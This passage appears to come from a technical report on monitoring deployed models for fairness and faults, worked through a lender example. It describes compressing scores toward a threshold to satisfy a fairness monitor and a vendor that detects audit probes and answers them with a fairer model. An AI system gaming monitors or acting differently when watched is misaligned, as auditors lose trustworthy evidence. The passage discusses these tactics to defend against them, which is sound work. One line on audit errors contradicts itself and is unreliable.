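Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, call the difficulty of learning this distance a barrier to using individual fairness. Their algorithm learns it from answers to questions about which of two people a third person more closely resembles. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes showing people pairs of defendants who are close under a candidate distance but have very different risk scores. If many people consider the different scores fair, the distance probably omits something they think is relevant.

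Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, ran separate studies of which defendants people consider similar and how large a gap in their scores people accept. In the first, ten people judged 500 pairs of Black COMPAS defendants and 500 pairs of white ones without seeing race. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the second, 30 Black and 30 white respondents each judged 200 pairs. The typical gap that a respondent would accept half the time was 3.9 percentage points for the Black panel and 6.3 for the white panel. A stricter measure gave 3.5 and 6.0 points, but the interval for the difference included zero, so the panels may not disagree. Individual respondents clearly did, with agreement of only 0.40 within the Black panel and 0.43 within the white panel.

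Shah then shows how a model can meet such a tolerance without changing how it treats anyone. Moving every score nine tenths of the way towards the decision threshold reduced violations from 22% to zero. No decision changed, so accuracy stayed at 68.1%, but the scores became worse estimates of probability. The lender's vendor could do the same around its threshold of 0.60, turning scores of 0.57 and 0.90 into 0.597 and 0.63. A monitor with a tolerance of 0.05 would not flag the pair, even though one applicant was refused and the other approved. The lender should check decisions as well as scores, and check that the scores still match repayment rates.

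For a first version, the lender can write down the features, scaling, radius and tolerance before looking at any violations. It can also ask underwriters and applicants from both groups to judge a sample of pairs at the edge of the radius. It should compare only decisions from the same model version.

### When the same input gives different outputs

The condition assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, but many language models do not. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. With slightly altered inputs, the figures were 57% and 27%. A monitor that ignored the repeats would wrongly attribute all of the variation to the alterations.

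*GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one large model at temperature 0. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch can slightly change the arithmetic. With software designed to remove this effect, all 1,000 completions were identical. A lender that runs its own model can install such software, but one that buys predictions usually can't.

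Suppose the lender's agent approves a certain kind of applicant 90% of the time. Two identical applicants of this kind receive different decisions with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If the store already holds ten such applicants, the next one receives a different decision from at least one of them about 69% of the time. The violation rate therefore rises as the store grows, even though the agent treats everyone alike.

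The monitor can separate randomness from unequal treatment by comparing output probabilities instead of single outputs. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* notes that there are established distances between probability distributions for this purpose. If the agent would approve one applicant 90% of the time and a similar one 80% of the time, the distance is 0.1. But the lender must call the agent about 200 times for each applicant to detect that difference reliably.

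A check that takes less computation is to rerun a sample of inputs unchanged and compare the rate of disagreement between repeated runs to the rate between similar pairs. If both rates are 18%, the similar pairs add no evidence of unequal treatment. For letters and other free text, the monitor should compare meaning or a grader's labels, because two letters can give the same answer in different words.

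### Monitors for perception models

A *perception model* turns camera images or other sensor data into information that a machine acts on, such as the position of a runway. Nobody labels those images in flight, so Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend monitoring proxies, which they call surrogates, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*. They also recommend placing a monitor at each point where a failure could enter, because a fault in one component can spread to the next.

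In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a runway detector. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the design limits. The second checks whether the image's brightness, saturation and similar properties are normal for the training data. The third compares values inside the network with those from correct detections. The detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images.

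| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Correct images rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 23% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% | 6.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 31.1% |

Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the full set was only slightly better than chance. The monitor inside the network was nearly twice as good as chance, but did much worse on deliberately degraded images. It also needs access that a buyer of the model may not have. The image-property monitor caught nearly all errors for many kinds of degradation, but often by rejecting almost every image. With light random noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability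 is still too great for safety-critical use.

These monitors check each image separately, but video also makes it possible to compare similar inputs. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so video provides many close pairs, and if an object vanishes for one frame, that is probably an error. Dario and colleagues list such consistency checks among existing methods and note that they usually have to be designed for one application.

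The system still has to act after a monitor flags the model's output as unreliable. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses the example of a car that detects its lane incorrectly in fog. Given a controller that would be safe with perfect perception, the task is to find one that keeps the car safe despite such errors. The new controller should also interfere as little as possible, which rules out simply stopping the car.

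## What observed traces cannot establish

A monitor can score only the calls that reached the model and that someone recorded. Better formulas and tighter error bounds don't remove this limit, although other evidence can often make up for part of it.

### People and inputs that never reached the model

Suppose the lender checks 10,000 independent decisions for a fault that a single record can reveal, such as an approval letter sent to a refused applicant, and finds none. If the fault occurs at rate *p*, the chance of 10,000 clean records is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.03%, so the lender can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of records. At 110,000 decisions a year, a rate of 0.03% would still mean 33 faults a year.

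The bound is weaker for smaller groups. If 2,000 of the records come from group B, the bound for B is 0.15%. If only 30 come from self-employed people under 25, the bound for them is about 10%. Conflicts between similar applicants need a separate calculation, because even a long trace may contain few similar pairs.

Serious errors in a small part of the traffic can also disappear in an average. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, examined 2.9 million predictions of whether patients at a New York hospital group would miss their appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. These appointments made up 0.07% of the records, so the error changed the overall average by about 0.02 percentage points. Many of the evening appointments were for women's health services, which were much less common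 at other times of day.

The trace doesn't include non-applicants. Some may have expected a refusal, and others may never have seen the lender's advertisements. The 0.03% limit holds only for traffic like that already received by the lender, so it doesn't apply to people who never applied.

Reweighting is a partial remedy. Suppose 20 of the 200 applicants from B have short credit histories, and the model approves 6 of them (30%) and 98 of the other 180 (54.4%), for an overall rate of 52%. If a credit bureau reports that 40% of potential borrowers in B have short histories, the reweighted rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 54.4%, or about 45%.

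That estimate depends heavily on 20 people, and it assumes that those who stayed away resemble those who applied with similar histories. If nobody with a short history had applied, there would be no records to reweight. The lender would then need probes, which show what the model outputs for invented applicants but can't show how many real people like them exist.

A single violation disproves global robustness, but a trace without violations can't prove it, however long the trace is. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, another model could always produce the same trace and still violate robustness on a pair of inputs that nobody has sent.

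Gupta and colleagues reply that a model with such a flaw may still be acceptable if the flawed inputs never occur in use. This standard is reasonable for judging a model's past use but less reassuring about its future use, when the applicants may change or an attacker may search for exactly those inputs.

### Why the past does not fix the future

Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can determine long-run fairness if the process may change in any way at any time. They represent decisions as coin tosses. In one process, every toss lands tails, so the long-run share of heads is 0. In another, the first *k* tosses land tails and all later ones land heads, so the long-run share is 1.

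The two traces are identical for the first *k* tosses, so a monitor must report the same interval for both. To be correct in both cases, the interval must stretch from 0 to 1, but that interval is correct for every process and therefore useless. Waiting longer doesn't help, because *k* can be any number. In the lender's case, a model that has treated both groups equally for ten years could start refusing every applicant from group B tomorrow.

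An average can move only so far after a few new decisions, but it can move much further after many. The model has approved 104 of 200 applicants from B. After 50 more, the approval rate over all 250 must be between 104/250 (41.6%) and 154/250 (61.6%), whatever the model does. After 2,000 more, it could be anywhere from 4.7% to 95.6%.

Assuming a constant chance of approval narrows the range greatly. With 95% confidence, the expected approval rate over the 250 applicants is then 52%, plus or minus 1.9 points. Other assumptions answer other questions:

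| What the lender assumes | What a monitor can then establish | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The outcomes so far, exactly | It can't |
| The chances of approval never change | Past and future chances, over any period | The lender retrains the model, or different people apply |
| The process is a Markov chain whose states the monitor sees | Expected fairness a fixed number of decisions ahead | A hidden budget affects approvals |
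| The chain is partly hidden but settled, with a known limit on its mixing time | The long-run average | The limit is only a guess |
| Each outcome changes the chances by a known amount | The current chances and their average so far | The amounts are wrong |

The table distinguishes outcomes from chances because either can be fair when the other is not. Equal chances can produce unequal outcomes by luck, so the monitor needs error bounds.

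An enforcer described by Cano and colleagues shows the reverse. It approves an applicant only if the approval rate so far for that applicant's group is at or below a target. With a target of 56% for each group, 800 applicants from A and 200 from B would end with approval rates less than one point apart. But each decision would depend only on earlier decisions for the same group, so a creditworthy applicant could be refused because the group's rate was above the target when they applied.

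A report on how the lender treated last year's applicants should use the outcomes, which the trace records exactly. A claim about next month's applicants is about probabilities, so it depends on an assumption about what will stay the same. The lender can enforce part of that assumption by keeping the model, transformation and threshold fixed, and by starting a new assessment whenever it changes one of them. The lender can't control who applies, so it still needs a change detector, which can raise an alarm only after a change has begun.

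### Why a disparity is not its cause

The following table divides the 1,000 applicants behind the lender's 8-point gap by income.

| Income | A: approved / applied | B: approved / applied | Approval rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 192 / 240 | 32 / 40 | 80% |
| Middle | 240 / 400 | 48 / 80 | 60% |
| Low | 48 / 160 | 24 / 80 | 30% |
| All | 480 / 800 | 104 / 200 | 60% for A, 52% for B |

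As in the earlier example with loan sizes, the approval rates are equal within each band. The overall gap exists because 40% of applicants from B have low incomes, compared with 20% of those from A.

The 8-point gap doesn't establish discrimination, because it may reflect differences in whether people can afford their loans, which is a legitimate concern for a lender. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that overall comparisons can make the effect of a relevant feature look like bias. Forcing the rates to be equal may then make the model less useful.

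Equal approval rates within income bands don't rule out discrimination either. The model may give income more weight than repayment records justify. If most low-income applicants would repay, approving only 30% of them would harm B more than A without a good reason. The trace alone can't show whether this is the case, because it has no repayment outcomes for refused applicants.

Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment inside a band. Suppose half of A's middle-income applicants have good credit scores, compared with three quarters of B's:

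| Middle-income applicants | A: approved / applied | B: approved / applied |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit score | 160 / 200 (80%) | 42 / 60 (70%) |
| Poor credit score | 80 / 200 (40%) | 6 / 20 (30%) |
| All | 240 / 400 (60%) | 48 / 80 (60%) |

The model is 10 percentage points less likely to approve an applicant from B at either credit score level, but the overall approval rates are equal because applicants from B have better scores. Accounting for another factor could change the comparison again, and the table doesn't show when to stop adding factors.

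Ferrara describes a test for such leftover differences in rankings. The test removes from both the ranking and the group attribute whatever the recorded features can predict, then measures the association that remains between the two. It needs no access to the model's internals. If the remaining association is strong, the recorded features don't account for the disparity. The cause could still be a legitimate factor that nobody recorded, such as a pay slip that an underwriter saw.

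A model can also favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the effects cancel out. Ferrara's method estimates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to guess people's groups from those contributions. If the guesses are better than chance, the first model reaches its decisions about the groups in different ways. The method can detect differences that approval rates hide, but an ordinary trace doesn't contain the feature contributions it needs.

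To decide whether a disparity is discrimination, the lender has to state which factors may legitimately affect a decision and how strongly. Evidence about repayment can inform that choice, but the choice is also legal and moral. If a district has low incomes because employers there discriminated in the past, the lender can't determine whether it may rely on income by collecting more loan records.

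### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Predictions can change the outcomes that a monitor later uses to judge them. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a septic shock model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, the predicted event doesn't happen.

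Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of low blood pressure, and doctors treat 80 of them. If treatment halves the risk, about 16 of the treated patients and 8 of the untreated ones develop low blood pressure. The observed rate in the log is then 24%, so the model appears to overestimate the risk, and a more effective treatment would make it appear even less accurate. Treatment protected about 16 of the 76 patients who look like false alarms, but the log doesn't show which ones.

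The opposite error makes a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, so the hospital withholds the machine, and the patient dies as predicted. After several years of such decisions, retraining lowers the prediction for similar patients to 0%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this feedback self-fulfilling and the feedback in the sepsis example self-negating.

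Feedback can affect a model's inputs too. Noori and colleagues logged BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure, during 212 admissions to an intensive care unit in Bern. In the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure, 74% of patients had a lactate test, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods without an alarm. BEACON uses lactate results, so its alarms may have changed its own later inputs. The researchers note that the difference doesn't prove the alarms led to more testing, since doctors may have ordered the tests because they saw for themselves that the patient was getting worse.

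The same log revealed a fault that earlier tests had largely missed. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor might have taken the falling prediction as a sign of improvement when it reflected old data. The earlier evaluation had excluded moments when lactate or blood-pressure measurements were missing, which is when this problem occurs.

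A hospital might try to avoid the effect of treatment by scoring the model only on untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can cause false alarms or delay real ones, because untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk. They prove that monitoring untreated patients can still work if it compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two further conditions holds:

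- Among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- Doctors do select sicker patients for treatment, but the resulting error stays constant over time.

Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% do have a 30% chance of shock without treatment. Doctors treat those who look sickest, so only 22% of the untreated patients develop shock. If this 8-point error stays constant, a later rise in the untreated patients' rate to 32% means the true risk has risen to 40%. But if doctors come to trust the model and treat more of the patients it flags, the untreated patients' rate might fall to 15% while the model is no less accurate. The log alone can't confirm either condition.

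A randomised trial gives better evidence. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest assigning some hospitals or wards to use the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those elsewhere. This tests whether using the model helps patients, even if its predictions no longer match what happens. Such trials are slow and expensive, and may be unethical if they withhold a useful warning.

Without a trial, the hospital should at least record who saw each warning, what they did and when. Balcarcel and colleagues note that these records can help distinguish a model that has become worse from one whose warnings prompted effective treatment. A lender has the same problem if it offers smaller loans to applicants with low scores. If those applicants repay, their low scores may look mistaken even if they would have defaulted on larger loans.

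### When the log's keeper has something to hide

A lender that keeps its own log can change it. One protection is a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and breaks the link to the next one. The lender could recompute the chain after making a change, so somebody else must hold a recent fingerprint. If a regulator receives the latest fingerprint every midnight, the lender can't secretly rewrite decisions logged before then, but it can still delete any logged since.

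A hash chain can't reveal a decision that the lender never recorded. If a fault drops refusals before they reach the log, as in the earlier example, the remaining records still form a valid chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) tests a system that permits an action only after its record is safely stored. Saving the loan decision and its record in one database transaction is a similar safeguard. Either safeguard works only if every decision has to pass through it, and a dishonest lender could build a route around it.

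When one log lacks necessary records, an auditor needs a second log with a different keeper. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent's log alone can't support the claim. An auditor also needs the log of the server that issues approvals and the log of the mail gateway through which every outgoing email must pass. A single such email delivered by the gateway contradicts the claim if the approval log is complete and contains no approval for it. To support the claim, the auditor must match every relevant email at the gateway with an approval. If a necessary record is missing and the auditor has found no violation, the claim remains undecided.

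The company that posts the lender's decision letters could provide an independent count of refusals. A match with the lender's own count offers no protection, however, if the two companies collude or if some applicants never receive a letter.

The lender could also pass an audit with one model and then use another. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study a less hostile version of this problem, in which the model's owner tells the auditor what kinds of update it may make. Earlier work by Yan and Zhang required an updated model to keep its answers on a chosen set of test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that the set would have to be so informative that the model could hardly change.

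In their method, the auditor receives a random sample of inputs with the current model's decisions, and the set of permitted replacement models. The auditor estimates the current demographic parity difference, ignoring which group it favours, then looks for permitted replacements with nearly the same value. In a *weak* audit, the auditor has to find one such model, and in a *strong* audit, all of them. The owner can then choose any of the approved models without changing the measured fairness by more than the agreed tolerance.

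The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how varied the permitted models are. For a finite set of models, a weak audit needs at most a number proportional to

(18/ε²) ln(8*N*/δ),

where *N* is the number of models, ε the tolerance and δ the chance of error. With 1,000 models, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of error, this expression is about 86,000. Halving the tolerance makes it four times as large, whereas doubling the number of models adds only about 6%.

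For infinite sets of permitted models, Ajarra and Basu define the *SP dimension*, which measures how many distinct patterns of treatment between the groups the models can produce. If this dimension is infinite, no number of decisions is enough for even a weak audit. Therefore, an owner that reserves the right to make any update at all can't get a useful guarantee in advance.

The experiments replaced a simple model with a neural network or a set of decision trees, using a limited sample of candidate replacements. With 1,000 labelled decisions, the error in the estimated parity difference was 2.3 points on COMPAS data and 0.8 on student data. Both errors contradict the text's claim that errors stayed within the tolerance of 0.5 points. The method also relies on the owner to describe its updates honestly and to supply decisions from the model it actually uses.

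A dishonest vendor might recognise an auditor's probes, for instance if the same set arrives every morning, and answer them with a fairer model. Making probes look like ordinary applications helps. A stronger check is to select real decisions at random after the vendor has made them and rerun their inputs on the model that the auditor examined. If the vendor's answers differ from that model's on 1% of real decisions, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The auditor needs an exact copy of the model and a complete list of decisions to do this.

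Cryptography can reduce the need to hand over a copy of the model. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The model's owner first publishes a *commitment*, a value that binds the owner to one set of parameters without revealing them, and then proves a statement about the model with those parameters. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, used this approach to prove a fairness score for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They estimate that this is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods, which were practical only for models with hundreds or thousands of parameters.

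FairZK is fast because it doesn't prove the model's answer for each person in a dataset. It calculates a limit on the gap between groups from the model's parameters and summary statistics about the population, such as the difference in average income. For a model that simply adds up weighted features, the gap in average scores is

Σ *w*ᵢδᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of a feature and δᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages for it. Neural networks require more complicated limits, because their layers transform the features.

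The proof is only as relevant as those statistics, and national census figures may describe the lender's applicants poorly because people who apply for loans differ from people who don't. The limit also concerns the model's average output before the lender applies its approval threshold. Two groups could both have an average score of 0.60, but if most of A's scores were close to 0.61 and a few were very low, while B's were spread evenly around 0.60, a lender with a threshold of 0.60 would approve far more of A.

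Zhang and colleagues prove only that the committed model meets the stated limit. An applicant would also need proof that this model produced their score, which the researchers leave to a later step. Even that proof wouldn't cover cases where an underwriter overrides the score, so the lender would still need to keep a complete log of its final decisions.

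## Testing the monitor and acting on its alarms

Before relying on a monitor, a lender needs to know how often it raises false alarms, how often it misses real faults, and how long it takes to detect them. The lender can measure all three by running the monitor on traces for which the right answer is already known.

### Replaying old traces and injecting faults

To measure false alarms, the lender replays old trace records through the monitor in their original order. At each step, the monitor should receive only the data that had arrived by then, so that a default in June can't affect a score for March.

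An old trace may contain a real gap that nobody noticed. The lender can remove it by shuffling the group attribute among each week's records, so that any alarm on the shuffled trace is false. If 584 of 1,000 decisions are approvals and 200 applicants are labelled B, a gap of 8 points or more in either direction will occur in fewer than one shuffle in 20.

To measure missed faults and detection delay, the lender adds a fault of known size to a copy of the trace. For example, it can lower B's approval rate from 52% to 42% by turning about one in five of B's approvals into refusals from a chosen date. The table shows the results to expect from such tests on a simple monitor that checks 1,000 new decisions a week. The monitor tests at the 5% level, so it raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 7.6 points in either direction.

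| True gap | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm | Chance of no alarm in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 20 weeks | 81% |
| 4 points | 18% | 5.7 weeks | 46% |
| 8 points | 54% | 1.9 weeks | 5% |
| 12 points | 87% | 1.2 weeks | Under 0.1% |

Each test needs many runs. If the monitor detects a fault in 50 of 100 runs, its true detection rate could be from about 40% to 60%. If it raises no alarm in 60 fault-free weeks, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5% a week.

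Changing decisions in the log tests only the monitor's calculations. To test the whole system, the lender has to introduce the fault earlier. It could blank out a credit-bureau field for people with short histories, run the altered inputs through a copy of the model, and send the results through the usual logger. It should also damage the log, for instance by deleting 40% of B's refusals, to check that the monitor withholds the score.

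Naveed and colleagues recommend injecting several kinds of fault, including corrupted data, preprocessing errors, infrastructure failures and combinations of these. They also recommend checking whether the monitor identifies the component where the fault began, and measuring how much manual work it takes to get from the alarm to a remedy.

Past incidents are also useful tests, but there are usually few of them, and if a threshold was set to catch a particular incident, catching it doesn't show that the monitor will catch new ones. Naveed and colleagues therefore advise checking thresholds on a later period than the one used to set them. Once the monitor is live, they suggest examining a sample of cases it did not flag, because investigating only the alarms can't reveal what it missed.

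### Many groups and many scores

A lender that tracks five measures at each of ten branches has 50 scores to test. If it tests each score weekly at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it will average 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week. If one real fault occurs every ten weeks, its staff will investigate about 25 false alarms for each real fault. Naveed and colleagues found that badly set thresholds cause *alert fatigue*, in which engineers become desensitised to alarms.

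The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of scores. Testing each of the 50 scores at 0.1% limits the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5%, even if the scores are related. Cano and colleagues use the same reasoning to make the intervals from several monitors correct at the same time.

The correction makes the monitor less sensitive. For a score based on 1,000 decisions, the alarm limit rises from 7.6 points to 12.8, and the chance of detecting a 12-point gap in a given week falls from 87% to 42%.

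The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false alarms among the alarms raised. It uses each score's *p-value*, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing were wrong. The lender sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with a threshold of *i* × 0.05 / 50. The lender then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and raises an alarm for that score and every score before it.

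| Position | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0028 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

If all later p-values are also above their limits, Benjamini–Hochberg raises three alarms here and Bonferroni raises one. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires scores that are independent or tend to rise and fall together. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a weekly list of leads for an analyst, while Bonferroni is better for alarms that could suspend a model.

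Both calculations cover a single week. To cover every week at once, the lender can run a betting test for each score and raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 50 × 20 = 1,000. The chance that any test ever raises a false alarm is then at most 5%. If the approval rates are 60% and 52% and the lender uses the best stake, the higher threshold increases the typical wait for an alarm from about 460 rounds to about 1,060.

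Comparing the best-treated group with the worst-treated one causes a related problem. Suppose the lender divides 1,000 applicants into ten groups of 100, and the model approves each applicant with the same 58% probability. Chance alone will produce an average gap of about 15 points between the highest and lowest approval rates. A limit of 10 points, which may be sensible for two large groups, would raise an alarm almost every time.

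Corrections work best when there are fewer scores to correct. The lender can let only a handful of scores raise alarms and use the rest to investigate those alarms. It should also combine alarms that probably have the same cause, since one faulty credit-bureau field could set off alarms at all ten branches.

### What published evaluations show

Few published monitors come with this kind of evidence. The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources, of which 78 present an approach or a tool.

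| Evaluation | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled: 11 on public data, 11 on private data, 2 user studies | 24 |
| Live production | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 are outside the academic literature, and most of these are websites for monitoring tools. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another claims to have monitored over 10 billion predictions. Neither number measures how many faults the product missed. Evidence is especially scarce for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites.

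The review gives four of the nine live studies as examples. They cover a tool that checks the health of models at LinkedIn, a data-validation platform, a framework for models used in public policy, and Anthropic's classifiers for blocking *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The review doesn't report what each of the nine found, so it shows that nine teams tested their monitors in service, but not whether the monitors worked well.

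The evaluations most often measure model accuracy, running speed and data quality, and rarely measure effects on staff or business results. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for false-alarm rates and detection delays on faults of stated sizes, then repeat the test on its own records.

### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the gap over the lender's latest 1,000 decisions is 17 points, and the monitor raises an alarm. The lender should first check the log, because that is quick and a logging fault can produce a gap by itself. It compares the log's counts of approvals and refusals in each group with those in its loan system, removes repeated requests, and checks that nobody has changed the source of the group labels. If the score came from a grader, the lender also checks the grader's version.

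If the log is sound, the lender looks for the part of the traffic where the gap arose. In this example, the lender had sent half the applications to a new version of the model.

| Version | A: approved / applied | B: approved / applied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 240 / 400 (60%) | 52 / 100 (52%) | 8 points |
| 7.3 | 240 / 400 (60%) | 34 / 100 (34%) | 26 points |
| Both | 480 / 800 (60%) | 86 / 200 (43%) | 17 points |

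The table suggests that version 7.3 is the cause but doesn't prove it, because the two versions may have received different applicants. The difference may also be due to chance, since an analyst who divides the records in 20 ways and tests each at the 5% level will find one false difference on average. Replaying version 7.3's applicants through version 7.2 can settle the question. Suppose version 7.2 approves 51 of the 100 applicants from B, and the 17 whom only version 7.2 approves all left the income box blank. The analyst then finds that the new transformation fills the blank with zero instead of the median income.

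The lender then judges how serious the harm is. A software fault made version 7.3 refuse 17 people, and would make it refuse about 34 a week if it handled all the traffic. This is serious enough to act on immediately, especially as going back to version 7.2 is easy. A 2-point rise caused by a change in who applies would be less urgent and might need no change to the model.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
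|---|---|---|
| Correct the fault | The cause is known and limited | The correction harms someone else |
| Roll back | The fault arrived with a new version | The old version may not suit today's inputs |
| Replace the model | The model no longer suits its applicants, and a tested alternative exists | The alternative has faults of its own |
| Accept the score | The harm is small or the difference is justified | Nobody looks at it again |

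In this case, the lender would roll back to version 7.2, correct the transformation, and reconsider the 17 refusals. A lender that accepts a score should record the reason, the person who decided, and a date to review the decision.

Decision thresholds can be adjusted without retraining the model. Narla tested a program that chooses a separate threshold for each group to equalise the rates of positive predictions. The gap between groups narrowed in nine of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened in three of the four where it had been below 5. All but one of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups, and the other did not recur when the program chose its thresholds on records the model had not been trained on. The cases where a small gap widened suggest that a lender should not adjust a model that is already close to its target.

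Closing the gap between groups can hide a bad result. On one set of consumer loans, a model labelled people in the lowest income quarter as likely to default 2.8 times as often as people in the highest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from the program's other aim, balancing accuracy between defaulters and repayers. The lender should therefore check each group's predicted default rate before and after a correction, as well as the gap.

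Tracing an alarm to its cause is harder in practice than in this example. It was the most frequently reported difficulty in the review by Naveed and colleagues (31 sources), followed by gaps in organisation and skills (30). The lender should decide in advance who investigates an alarm and who may suspend the model. After responding, it should check whether the problem is gone, how long recovery took, and whether the change caused trouble elsewhere.

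The automatic responses in the review are mostly filters that block unacceptable outputs and programs that retrain the model. Naveed and colleagues propose introducing any new automatic response in stages. The system would first recommend an action, then carry it out with a person's approval, and act alone only after its choices have proved correct. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions.

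### Replacing a model automatically

Anisetti and colleagues choose a replacement model automatically. In their example, a court has several bail models that its provider trained in advance. One sets bail while the system keeps testing all of them on incoming cases to decide which to use next. This avoids retraining a model while it is in service.

To test a model on a case, the system probes the model and computes the bail-variance score. The model passes if the variance is below a fixed limit. A variance just above the limit counts the same as a very large one.

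For each model, the system keeps two numbers, α and β. A pass adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. The two numbers define a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each possible pass rate is. Its average is α / (α + β), and it narrows as results accumulate.

Testing every model on every case would take many extra calls, so the system uses *Thompson sampling*. For each new case, it draws a random pass rate from every model's curve and tests only the model with the highest draw. For example, if one model is at Beta(80, 20), with an average of 80%, and another is at Beta(3, 2), with an average of 60%, the second curve is so wide that its draw is higher about one time in five. Most tests therefore go to the models that seem best, but uncertain ones are still tested sometimes. Such methods are called *multi-armed bandits*, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown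 payouts.

The system compares the models over a window of cases, which ends when further testing is unlikely to reveal a much better model. To judge this, it repeatedly draws a pass rate for every model and computes

*r* = (highest draw − leader's draw) / leader's draw.

If the draw is 0.90 for the leader and 0.92 for another model, *r* is 2.2%. The window closes when *r* is below 1% in at least 95% of these simulated draws and the system has tested a minimum number of cases. Raising the 1% limit shortens the windows but makes the system more likely to settle on a worse model.

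Starting each window without any earlier results would make the choice of model erratic, so the system can carry over a fraction of the old results as *memory*. Suppose a model ends a window at Beta(110, 2) and the memory is 10%. Multiplying gives 11 and 0.2. The system rounds these down to 11 and 0, then raises any zero to 1, so the model starts the next window at Beta(11, 1). Its average pass rate falls from 98% to 92%, and the central 95% of its curve widens from about 95–99.8% to 72–99.8%. The model keeps an advantage that new results can easily overturn. But the rounding loses information, because a model with 19 failures would also start the next window with a β of 1.

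At the end of each window, the system ranks the models by α / (α + β) and uses the top one in the next window. For Beta(110, 2), this value is 0.98.

The model in use might get worse before the window ends, so the system also allows *early substitution*. After each case, it divides the simulated pass rate of the model in use by that of the best model and averages these ratios over the window so far. If the average is below 1 by more than a chosen threshold, such as 10%, the system switches to the second-ranked model.

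This average responds slowly to a sudden failure. If the ratio is 1 for the first 200 cases and then drops to 0.5, the average takes another 50 cases to fall to 0.9. In an example from Anisetti and colleagues, another model began to outperform the one in use at around case 87, but the decline was too mild to trigger an early substitution, so the switch happened when the window closed at case 290.

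### The bail experiments

The researchers tested the method on public records of people awaiting trial in Connecticut's prisons, which have more than four million entries. They trained five models of the same simple type, Naive Bayes, each on a different random part of the training data. The models had similar accuracy, and the researchers compared them in ten runs, each with its own test data.

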